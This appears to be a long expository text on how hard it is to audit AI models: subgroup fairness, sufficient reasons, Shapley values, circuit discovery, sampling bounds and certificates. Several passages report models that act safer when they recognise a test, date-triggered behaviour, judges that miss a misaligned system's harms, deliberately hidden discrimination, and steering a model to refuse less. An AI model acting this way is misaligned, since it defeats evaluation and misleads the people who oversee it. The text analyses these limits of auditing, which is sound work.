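The 2026 result is compatible with the 2024 algorithm because, in the hard cases, the stripes narrow as the number of attributes grows, so the hidden gap slowly shrinks and eventually falls below any fixed margin of error. An auditor who only cares about gaps above, say, five percentage points may still have a polynomial-time method for half-population groups. An ordinary lending model is unlikely to make its decisions in secret stripes, though a developer who wanted to hide discrimination could build one that does.

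### When the audit finds nothing

If an audit finds an unfair group, anyone with the data can confirm it by counting the group's members and approvals. The claim that no group is treated unfairly covers every possible group, so a search that finds no unfair group supports it only to the extent that the search method can rule groups out.

The regression method from the Communities and Crime experiment can miss even the example that opened this section. Regression weights each attribute by how it relates to the decisions. Neither race nor gender is related to approval on its own, so both weights are zero and the auditor finds nothing. Yet black men are a linear-threshold group, because a rule that gives one point for being black and one for being male, with a cut-off of two, selects exactly them. Adding a column for "black and male" would reveal the gap, but regression with a column for every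 pair of attributes would still miss the model that counts three statements.

| Method | What it establishes if it finds no gap above the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Test of one named group | That group is within the tolerance |
| Complete list of combinations | Every listed group is within the tolerance |
| Exact search that finishes | The same, if the solver is correct |
| Exact search that runs out of time | The largest gap is below whatever upper bound the solver has reached |
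| Regression or another heuristic | This method found no such group |

All these results describe the applicants in the data. Extending them to future applicants adds sampling error.

Hsu and colleagues warn against treating a solver's failure to find an unfair group as proof of fairness, because commercial solvers get part of their speed from methods that can produce errors. Rounding errors can affect the result, as can faults in the complicated rules for skipping parts of the search.

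For Gaussian data, the 2024 algorithm can support a stronger conclusion than a heuristic can. Hsu and colleagues point to recent methods that can test whether the data have the properties the algorithm needs. If the data pass and the algorithm finds no significant gap, the auditor can certify, with high probability, that the model is fair to every half-population group within the margin of error. That guarantee wouldn't cover the black women in the General Motors case, because race and gender don't follow bell curves when recorded as categories. Hsu and colleagues leave better guarantees for combinations of attributes to future work.

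## How hard is it to check that a stated reason was enough for a decision?

A fairness audit compares groups of applicants, but a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know why the bank refused their own application. Suppose the bank answers that the applicant has no savings and no guarantor. Both facts may be true, but they don't fully explain the refusal if the bank lends to other people who have neither.

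Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a machine-learning system to accept or reject papers. The editor could tell a rejected author which changes would have been enough for acceptance, or that the journal accepts only 1 in 20 papers that don't cite it. The editor could also explain that the system rejects every paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Together, the length and font size are a sufficient reason, meaning a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are.

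### A loan rule with four questions

Suppose the bank asks whether the applicant has a steady job, savings, a guarantor and a home of their own. It lends to anyone with a steady job and at least one of the other three. One applicant answers "no" to all four questions, and the bank refuses.

Checking the reason "no savings and no guarantor" means keeping those two answers and trying every combination of the others. Barceló and colleagues call each resulting form a completion.

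| Steady job | Home | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | refuse |
| yes | yes | **lend** |

The bank would lend to someone with a job and a home but no savings or guarantor, so the stated reason is not sufficient. The bank refuses all eight completions of "no steady job", so that reason is sufficient.

The next table covers all 16 sets of answers that the bank could give this applicant as a reason.

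| Answers held at "no" | Sets of this kind | Completions of each | Refusals | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16 | 9 | no |
| One of savings, guarantor and home | 3 | 8 | 5 | no |
| Two of savings, guarantor and home | 3 | 4 | 3 | no |
| Savings, guarantor and home | 1 | 2 | 2 | **yes** |
| Steady job alone | 1 | 8 | 8 | **yes** |
| Steady job and at least one other | 7 | 1 to 4 | all | **yes** |

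The complete form is always a sufficient reason, but it gives the applicant no useful information, so researchers look for short reasons. Here "no steady job" is the shortest. "No savings, no guarantor and no home" is longer but also minimal, because dropping any part of it would make it insufficient.

### Checking, searching and counting

Now suppose a neural network makes the decision from a form with 60 yes-or-no fields, and the bank gives a reason that mentions five of them. The other 55 fields have 2^55 completions, which would take over a year to test at a billion a second. A single completion that changes the decision shows that the reason was not enough, so the problem is in coNP. Barceló and colleagues show that the problem is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. If the reason mentions no fields, it is enough only if the network refuses everyone, and checking that is an ordinary verification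 problem.

Finding a smallest reason also requires a search over sets of fields. There are about 5.5 million ways to choose five fields out of 60, and each choice needs its own check of all completions. The question is whether there is a set of fields such that, for all completions, the decision stays the same. Questions of this form are at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and for ReLU networks this one is complete for that level.

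When a reason is not sufficient, we can still measure how close it comes by the share of completions that lead to the same decision. "No savings and no guarantor" leads to a refusal in three of four completions, or 75%. Computing this share exactly requires counting completions. Counting problems of this kind form the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), where the task is to count the certificates for an instance of an NP problem. For example, SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies a formula, and its #P counterpart is the problem of counting the assignments that do. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because anyone who knows the number also knows whether it is zero. It is probably much harder. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a computer with instant answers to counting questions could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time.

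The 75% also depends on treating all completions as equally likely. If 90% of applicants have a steady job and 60% own a home, independently of each other, the bank lends to 54% of those without savings or a guarantor and refuses only 46%.

### Shapley values

Many explanation tools give each feature a score instead of naming a sufficient set. A common choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, give the formula for the score of feature i in a model with n features:

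φ(i) = sum, over all sets S of features other than i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary. If a refusal counts as 1 and a loan as 0, v(S) is the share of completions that end in refusal. The formula therefore gives the average rise in this share when feature i is also fixed, taken over all the orders in which the features could be fixed.

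The table of 16 sets contains every v(S) for the loan rule. Fixing "no steady job" always raises the share of refusals to 1:

- From no fixed answers, the rise is 7/16, with a weight of 1/4.
- From one fixed answer, the rise is 3/8. Three sets have one fixed answer, each with a weight of 1/12.
- From two fixed answers, the rise is 1/4. Again there are three sets with a weight of 1/12 each.
- From three fixed answers, there is no rise, because the share is already 1.

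The total for "no steady job" is 17/64, or about 27 percentage points. Each of the other three answers scores about 6 points. The four scores add up to the difference between the average refusal rate of 56% and this applicant's 100%. They don't show which sets of answers are enough for a refusal, since the lack of savings gets a positive score even though "no steady job" is enough by itself.

With n features there are 2^n sets, and for a yes-or-no decision, computing each v(S) requires counting completions. Computing exact Shapley values is #P-complete for neural networks. Some models allow a shortcut that avoids going through every set, so the number of sets alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard.

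### Scorecards and decision trees

The loan rule can also be written as a scorecard. A steady job earns 3 points, each of the other three earns 1, and the bank lends at 4 points or more. We can check a reason for refusal by keeping the stated answers and giving every other question the answer that helps the applicant most. "No steady job" is a sufficient reason because the total can then be at most 3. "No savings and no guarantor" is not sufficient, since the applicant could still reach 4.

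Finding a smallest reason is just as easy. An applicant with every advantage would have 6 points, and the reason has to bring this total below 4. The bank first adds the answers that lose the most points, and the lack of a job is enough on its own.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each path ends with a decision. For the loan rule, it could test for a job, then savings, then a guarantor, then a home, stopping as soon as the decision is clear. A reason for refusal is sufficient if it rules out every path that ends in a loan, which is easy to check. Counting refusals is also easy, because a path that ends after k tests covers 2^(n−k) forms. There are nine refusals here, the eight forms without a job and the one with a job but nothing else.

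Finding a shortest reason in a decision tree can be hard. The applicant's answers differ from the first lending path on job and savings, from the second on job and guarantor, and from the third on job and home. The reason must include at least one answer from each pair. Finding the smallest set that meets many such requirements is the hitting set problem, one of Karp's NP-complete problems.

Barceló and colleagues prove their results for decision diagrams, a more general form of decision tree in which paths can merge.

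| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this reason sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Complete for the second level |
| How many completions lead to approval? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Would changing at most k answers change the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

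These results support the common view that networks are harder to explain than simple models, but they don't show that linear models or decision diagrams are easier on every question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that low complexity makes a model understandable to people. A computer can quickly check a decision tree with a million paths, but the tree would be too large for a person to follow.

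Counting is hard for linear models only when the weights have many digits. If a scorecard has 100 questions worth up to 20 points each, a program can go through the questions one by one and record how many completions give each total from 0 to 2,000. This takes about 200,000 additions. Bassan and colleagues suggest rounding a model's weights to make such methods practical. The resulting explanation is exact for the rounded model, so the bank should also make its decisions with that model.

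A claim about every applicant can be hard to check even for a scorecard. Suppose the bank says that one question, worth one point, never affects a decision. This is false if some possible applicant's other answers add up to exactly one point below the pass mark. Checking for such an applicant means deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) uses a similar argument to show that checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for every input is coNP-hard, even for linear models.

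### Additive models are not always easy to explain

A generalised additive model calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up. Practitioners usually consider such models interpretable because they can draw each feature's effect as a curve. Bassan and colleagues found that the difficulty of checking that a stated reason was enough for a decision depends on the inputs and on how the model calculates the contributions.

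If every feature has only a few possible values, a program can try each feature's values separately to find the most and least favourable, then proceed as with the scorecard. If a feature can be any number in a range and a neural network calculates its contribution, finding that network's highest output can be intractable, and checking a reason is coNP-complete, as it is for ordinary networks. If the contributions follow cubic curves instead, calculus gives their highest and lowest points, and checking is easy again.

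Shapley values, and how hard they are to calculate, depend on whether the bank wants to explain the score or the yes-or-no decision. In the scorecard, the applicant has 0 points and the average over all forms is 3. A missing job accounts for 1.5 points of the difference and each other "no" for 0.5. These values are easy to calculate because an answer shifts the average score by the same amount whichever other answers are fixed. The same isn't true of the decision, because one point matters only when the score is near the pass mark. Bassan and colleagues prove that computing exact Shapley values for the decision is #P-complete even when every feature has only a few possible values.

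Additive models also leave out interactions between features, such as savings mattering more for people without a job. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) add components that depend on several features. They prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason is then as hard as it is for general networks, even if there is a fixed limit on how many features each component uses.

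They also identify a manageable case, in which the interacting features fall into small, separate groups and a solver can treat each group as a single component. The number of solver calls then grows only in proportion to the size of the model, although each call may still be slow.

### Which part of the network did it?

An explanation can also refer to the inside of a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for circuits, small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other units are turned off.

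Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a sufficient circuit of a given size for one input. A proposed circuit is easy to test by running it on that input. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size is also intractable, and keeping the network shallow doesn't help.

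A weaker goal, finding a circuit that works on the tested input and contains at least one unit it cannot do without, is easy to reach. If the full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, then switching off the units one by one, in any order, must at some point break the behaviour. Repeatedly halving the list of units finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network with a million units. The circuit that remains just before the break meets the goal, but any number of its other units may be superfluous.

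Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why automated methods find interesting circuits that later turn out to be too large or to fail on other inputs. Trained networks might have structure that makes the ideal circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

A search that removes units one at a time can also stop too early. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which the output is 1 if an odd number of units are 1. One unit copies the input x2, and two others copy x1, so their effects cancel and the output equals x2. Removing any one of the three units changes the output, so the search keeps all three, even though removing both copies of x1 together would leave a single unit that is enough.

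### Provable explanations for small models

Verifiers can prove that a reason is sufficient if the network is small enough. The usual method starts with all the features and goes through them one at a time, dropping each one if a verifier proves that the rest are still sufficient. This needs one proof attempt per feature instead of a search over all sets of features, but the result depends on the order in which the features are tried. For the loan applicant, the method gives "no savings, no guarantor and no home" if it tries to drop the job first, and "no steady job" if it tries that last.

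*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the method by merging units that behave alike. The smaller network gives a range that is certain to contain the original network's output, so any reason sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. On handwritten digits, with a limit of 100 seconds per image, the average reason contained 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the usual method. On traffic signs, with a limit of 10,000 seconds, the averages were 231 and 502. *FAME* (2026) avoids going through the features in order and relies on graphics processors and fast, incomplete verifiers.

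A reason made up of 204 pixels may be hard for a person to use, but loan forms have fewer features. Refaeli and colleagues tested models with pairwise interactions in small groups on nine datasets. The table shows average results for four of them: two on credit, one on reoffending (COMPAS) and one on house prices.

| Dataset | Model accuracy | Smallest reason (share of features) | Time | Reason from dropping features in order | Time |
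|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 72.5% | 31% | 3.6 minutes | 66% | 51 minutes |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 74.1% | 21% | 12 minutes | 55% | 50 minutes |
| COMPAS | 68.0% | 20% | 40 seconds | 32% | 22 minutes |
| California Housing | 87.8% | 16% | 50 seconds | 17% | 10 seconds |

Waiting a few minutes for a reason would be acceptable in most loan decisions. The German Credit model is not impressive, though. About 70% of the people in that dataset are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would be right about 70% of the time.

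The guarantee is also weaker than the definition at the start of this section requires. In these experiments, the features outside the reason could move by at most 0.1 from the applicant's values. If the model scales incomes between €0 and €200,000 to a range from 0 to 1, the proof covers income changes of up to €20,000. A yes-or-no answer coded as 0 or 1 could not change at all. A bank that gave such a reason could truthfully tell the applicant that small changes to the other features would not have changed the decision, but it could not say the same of larger changes.

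Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to find circuits with a similar guarantee. Circuits chosen by testing sample inputs often lack this guarantee. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the proven circuits had 16 neurons on average and took about ten minutes each to find. For a network that classifies small photographs, they had 19 filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) and took 50 minutes. The proofs cover only small changes to chosen images.

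### What a refused applicant can check

An applicant can show with a single case that a stated reason wasn't enough for a decision. If the bank says it refused a loan because the applicant had no savings and no guarantor, the applicant needs to find only one customer who got a loan without either. The bank has the loan records and the applicant usually doesn't, so an ombudsman or regulator may have to look for that customer. If nobody finds one, the reason may still be insufficient, because someone with no savings or guarantor whose other circumstances would have led to a loan may not have applied yet.

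An applicant can't tell from a sufficient reason what to do next. Someone who hears "no steady job", finds one and applies again will be refused again, because they still have no savings, guarantor or home. The bank could also have given the lack of those three things as its reason, without mentioning the job. Both reasons would be true, so the bank can choose the one that suits it.

Advice about what to change is much easier to check. The bank can confirm "If you had had a steady job and savings, we would have lent to you" by running the model once. It can often also confirm that no shorter list of changes would have worked. On a form with 60 yes-or-no fields, there are only 36,050 ways to change up to three answers, so a computer can try them all even if the model is a large network. The problem is NP-complete only when the number of changes can grow with the number of fields.

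Neither kind of answer shows that the decision was justified. If a model refuses everyone from one district, the applicant's address is a sufficient reason, and a proof of this would be evidence against the bank.

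## How much can sampling establish when exhaustive checking is impossible?

If the bank's model has too many possible inputs to try and is too large for a verifier, the auditor can still run it on a random sample of applications. If none of them gets an illegal interest rate, the auditor can use the sample to estimate an upper limit on how often the model fails.

Let p be the failure rate, the probability that a randomly chosen application gets an illegal rate. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p this is very close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if the failure rate were above 3/n, all n tests would pass less than 5% of the time. When they do all pass, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

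A million tests without a failure put an upper limit of three per million on the failure rate. At that rate, a service used a billion times a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion requires about three billion tests without a failure. At one second per test, that would take one machine 95 years.

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the limit. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence only raises the 3 in 3/n to about 7, but a limit ten times lower needs ten times as many tests. One failure in the sample raises the limit at 95% confidence from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

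### Why the number of possible inputs drops out

The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs. Three million clean tests give a limit of one failure in a million whether the form has 30 yes-or-no fields or 100, because the chance that a test hits a failure depends only on the share of applications that fail, not on how many applications are possible. Sampling therefore works on systems far too large to check exhaustively, and the auditor doesn't need to know anything about how they work.

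The sample only puts a limit on the failure rate. It doesn't establish that no application ever gets an illegal rate. If every version of the 100-field form is equally likely, a failure rate of one in a million still means that 1.3 × 10^24 versions get one. This may not matter much when failures are accidents, but it matters when someone is looking for a form that the model gets wrong.

A low overall rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If one applicant in 1,000 has a particular disability, a million tests include only about 1,000 such people, so the upper limit on the rate for them is 0.3%. An auditor who wants a limit for every group faces the same search problem as in a fairness audit.

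### When the bound does not apply

Test inputs have to come from the same population as the inputs in actual use. For language models, even the wording can matter a great deal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Testing only the original wording would have missed the problem.

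A million test results may also come from far fewer than a million independent tests. If the auditor takes 1,000 applications and makes 1,000 trivial variations of each, the model may treat all the variations of an application alike. In the worst case, the sample provides only as much evidence as 1,000 tests, and the limit is 0.3% instead of 0.0003%. Reusing tests causes a similar problem. If the developer has adjusted the model until it passes a particular set of tests, passing that set is weak evidence that it will handle other cases correctly.

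A human or automated judge also has to recognise each failure. If the judge misses half of them at random, each test exposes a failure with probability p/2, so the limit doubles to 6/n. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will expose it. Angell and colleagues, who use language models as judges, acknowledge that these judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour they don't detect. Judges can also raise false alarms. If a model fails once in a million answers and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, there are about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure.

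Ladner and colleagues note that even when the rule is an exact inequality, rounding can determine whether a result very close to the limit counts as a failure.

Finally, the system has to behave in tests as it does in use. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models on texts that describe evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, suggesting that a model can appear safer than it is when it recognises a test. A model that changes its behaviour after a certain date would pass any number of tests before that date. When the developer retrains the model, the limit established by the old tests no longer applies to the new version.

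### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA worked out what statistical testing would involve for systems such as aircraft controls. Safety requirements for these systems typically allowed a failure probability of 10^-7 to 10^-9 for a mission of one to ten hours.

If a system fails once per billion ten-hour flights, testing one copy would take an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, to produce a failure. Testing ten copies at once would shorten the average to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 to 114 years. Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies. One failure would also be too little evidence for a good estimate of the failure rate.

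Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared, recording how far the failure rate fell, and projecting the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

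Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on only one input in ten billion. But versions written by different programmers may fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates, because doing so would take about as many tests as measuring the joint failure rate directly. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure rate of an AI model by that of the filter that checks its output.

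The argument is much weaker for systems that make few decisions. A flight controller that reads its inputs ten times a second does so 360,000 times in ten hours. For a system that takes one input a day and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected wait of 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million.

The bank's model is closer to the second case. If the bank decides 1,000 applications a day and accepts a 1% chance of at least one illegal rate in a year, it needs about 110 million clean tests. These would take 30 hours at 1,000 tests a second. Finding the applications is harder, because the bank would take 300 years to receive that many. The auditor would have to generate most of them by computer. The limit would then apply to the artificial applicants, and it would apply to real ones only if the generator imitated them well enough.

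### Where sampling and proof give different answers

A few experiments have applied both sampling and proof to the same networks. Hadad and colleagues, for example, searched for circuits by removing parts of a network as long as the output stayed close to the original network's. One version of the search checked this on sampled images, while the other used a verifier to prove it for every image within a small distance of those images. The researchers then examined whether the circuits from the first version also stayed close to the original network's output throughout that region.

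| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average time with sampling | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the circuits from the second version held, and they were somewhat larger on average.

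These results are consistent with the 3/n bound. The bound applies only when the test images are separate from those used to choose the circuit, and the search used the same images for both. A circuit also counts as a failure here if even one image in the region breaks it, so the percentages don't measure how often a typical nearby image would break it.

Failures are harder to find when someone has hidden them. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained each of 26 small networks to give the wrong label at ten points, the planted counterexamples, and the right label everywhere around them. One part of the training pushed the network towards a wrong answer at each planted point, but only by a small margin. The other part repeatedly searched the surrounding area for errors and corrected them. Strong search methods, one of which made 1,000 attempts of 5,000 steps each, failed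 to find 206 of the 260 counterexamples.

Random sampling would have done no better. Each planted point lies near a corner of the box of allowed inputs. In a network with 25 inputs, a random point has about one chance in 10^50 of landing as near to that corner as the planted point in every coordinate. The wrong answers are also fragile. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, changing each input by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the right label.

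Because the training was designed to hide these counterexamples, 206 out of 260 is not an estimate of how many ordinary failures a search would miss. The result matters most to an auditor who doesn't trust the developer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are flaws that no efficient test can detect.

Zhou and colleagues built the networks to test verifiers, since any verifier that reports one of these properties as proven must be wrong. Three verifiers reported such proofs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two used the same software library, which calculated invalid bounds for a type of layer that averages small patches of an image. Its code treated the patches as if they never overlapped. The library's developers found the error because of a test rather than a proof, and have since corrected it.

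### Estimating failures too rare to sample

An auditor can find failures more effectively with the guided search that verifiers use than by choosing inputs at random. Any failure it finds is real, but the number of failures can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because the search is biased towards unusual inputs. For the same reason, the 3/n limit on that rate doesn't apply when a guided search finds no failures.

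Importance sampling estimates the rate of rare failures by drawing samples in a way that makes failures common, then giving each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose a language model answers a certain question harmfully once in 10,000 tries, while an altered version does so half the time. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely to come from the altered version, it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. In 500 tries, the altered version gives about 250 harmful answers, which count as 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the right rate for the original model, one in 10,000. If an auditor ran the original model 500 times instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

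Angell and colleagues altered the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal values, which made it less likely to refuse. Their estimates mostly agreed with those from ordinary sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times as many samples.

They also found that a single answer reveals little about a model. They asked five small models 313 harmful questions, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These figures are reliable only if the judge that labels answers as harmful is extremely accurate. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer in about 63% of batches of 10,000, even if every answer were harmless.

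Importance sampling will usually give too low an estimate if the altered version of the model hardly ever gives some kind of harmful answer that the original gives. The lowest estimates are also hard to confirm. Angell and colleagues report one of 5 × 10^-12, which their comparison runs of 10,000 samples cannot distinguish from one in a million. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

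*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* posed a related problem in 2024. The task is to estimate how often random input text leads to a particular token when the model always picks its most likely next token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several methods on tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Their models had only one, two or four layers, so earlier researchers had been able to measure the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random texts.

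| Method | How it works | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling on texts | Searches for texts that produce the token, then reweights them | Often finds none and returns zero for the rarest tokens |
| Recombining internal values | Splits the model's internal values for each text into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part | Too high, especially for the rarest tokens |
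| Multilevel splitting | Approaches the token in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages | Closest to the truth overall, but errors vary more from token to token |

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a very rare event by breaking it into stages that are each fairly common. If one sample in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion, and no stage needs many samples. Parulekar and Liu apply the method to the model's internal values, which can change gradually, unlike text. But they have to assume how those values are distributed, and some of their worst underestimates came from an assumption that didn't fit the actual distribution.

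An estimate of zero is the most dangerous of these errors because it can be mistaken for safety. Earlier comparisons handled zeros by adjusting each method's results to fit the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead use a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. With a heavy penalty, the method that recombines internal values scored better than multilevel splitting because it tends to overestimate. The true values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion texts.

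### Forecasting from a small test to wide use

A developer may have only 1,000 test questions for a model that will receive far more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be. Each question has its own probability of getting a harmful answer, and much of the risk often comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities.

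They found that the highest probability tends to grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. If it is 10^-8 among 100 questions and 10^-4 among 1,000, the exponent has halved. The method assumes that the exponent will keep halving with each tenfold increase, which gives 10^-2 among 10,000 questions and 10^-1 among 100,000. In practice, the method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

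Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, or of a key word in it, rather than of any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. They were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time.

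The forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a trial release can help meet this assumption, but not if users start asking different questions over time. Angell and colleagues tested a similar forecast using their own estimates for reworded questions. They split the questions at random, using 30% for testing and 70% to stand in for later use. The forecast worked well, but because the split was random, most of the original questions probably had rewordings in both parts, so new topics would be a harder test.

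### What standards and laws ask for

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at its strictest safety level, but another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires high-risk AI systems to be tested against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. It doesn't specify a threshold, so the developer of a lending model has to decide whether one illegal rate in 10,000 or one in ten million is acceptable. Showing with 95% confidence that the model meets the first threshold takes about 30,000 tests with no illegal rates, and the second takes about 30 million.

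Fixing the test in advance matters as much as fixing the threshold. If the test allows no failures, a model that fails exactly as often as the threshold allows has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer can repeat the test with fresh samples and report only the best result, the model has an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The test also often rejects good models. A model that fails half as often as the threshold allows will pass only 22% of the time. To approve such models more reliably, the developer needs a larger sample and a rule that permits a few failures.

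In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) argue that digital computers may be unable to meet some legal requirements, such as transparency and a right to explanation. They interpret trustworthiness strictly, as guaranteed correctness, and prove that no algorithm can provide it for certain tasks whose inputs are exact real numbers. The obstacle disappears when the inputs are rounded to a fixed number of digits, but no algorithm can always determine which rounded values represent the original problem faithfully. Boche and colleagues accept that weaker notions of trustworthiness are more practical. One such notion is a probabilistic threshold, which allows wrong answers if they are rare enough.

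## Can the system supply a proof, so that the checker need not search?

An auditor who tests a sample learns roughly how often a system fails. To show that it never fails, someone has to rule out failure in every case. If the bank does this search and keeps the right record of it, the auditor only has to check the record.

For the small loan network from earlier, a slope of 0.4 gave a proof that no loan has a rate above 10%. An auditor who receives that slope can confirm the bound with one line of arithmetic, without searching. Ladner and colleagues hope to require verifiers to provide such checkable evidence in future competitions.

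### A lower bound that meets the route

Suppose an AI system gives A–B–C–D–A as the shortest round trip through four stops. The four roads on this route are 4, 5, 6 and 5 km long, so the trip is 20 km. The two unused roads, A–C and B–D, are 7 and 6 km long.

As evidence, the system gives each stop a number: 2 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 3 for D. The manager checks that no two stops have numbers that add up to more than the distance between them. Every round trip uses two roads at each stop, and each road is at least as long as the sum of the numbers at its ends. So every round trip is at least twice as long as the sum of all four numbers, or 20 km. The system's route is 20 km long, so no other route is shorter.

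With 20 stops, the manager would check 190 pairs instead of 6 × 10^16 routes. But even the best choice of numbers often gives too low a bound. For example, if two towns are 10 km apart and each has three stops that are 1 km from one another, the numbers can average at most 0.5. This gives a bound of 6 km, while the shortest round trip is 24 km. Adding the rule that every round trip crosses between the towns at least twice fixes this. The numbers account for only 1 km of each 10 km crossing, so the two crossings add another 18 km to the bound, which brings it to 24 km.

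Mathematicians have found many such rules. When the rules still leave a gap, the solver turns to branch and bound, for example by separating the routes that use a certain road from those that don't. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson published a bound that matched their tour of 49 US cities, and readers could check it by hand.

Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, did the same for a far larger test problem, which had taken over 136 processor-years to solve. The certificate is a 32-megabyte file containing the tour, 18,312 rules and a tree of cases. The tour is 142,382,641 long. Before the problem is split into cases, the rules show that every tour is at least 142,381,678.2 long. In each case of the tree, this lower bound rises above 142,382,640. Because all the distances are whole numbers, no tour can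 be shorter than the one in the file.

Checking the file took 569 hours on one machine, about 1/2,000 of the time needed to solve the problem. The checker spent almost all of that time on 826 rules that matched no known pattern, each of which it had to confirm by solving a smaller travelling salesman problem. Checking the bounds for all the cases took 70 seconds. Applegate and colleagues could have made the check faster by including proofs of the 826 rules, but the file would have been much larger.

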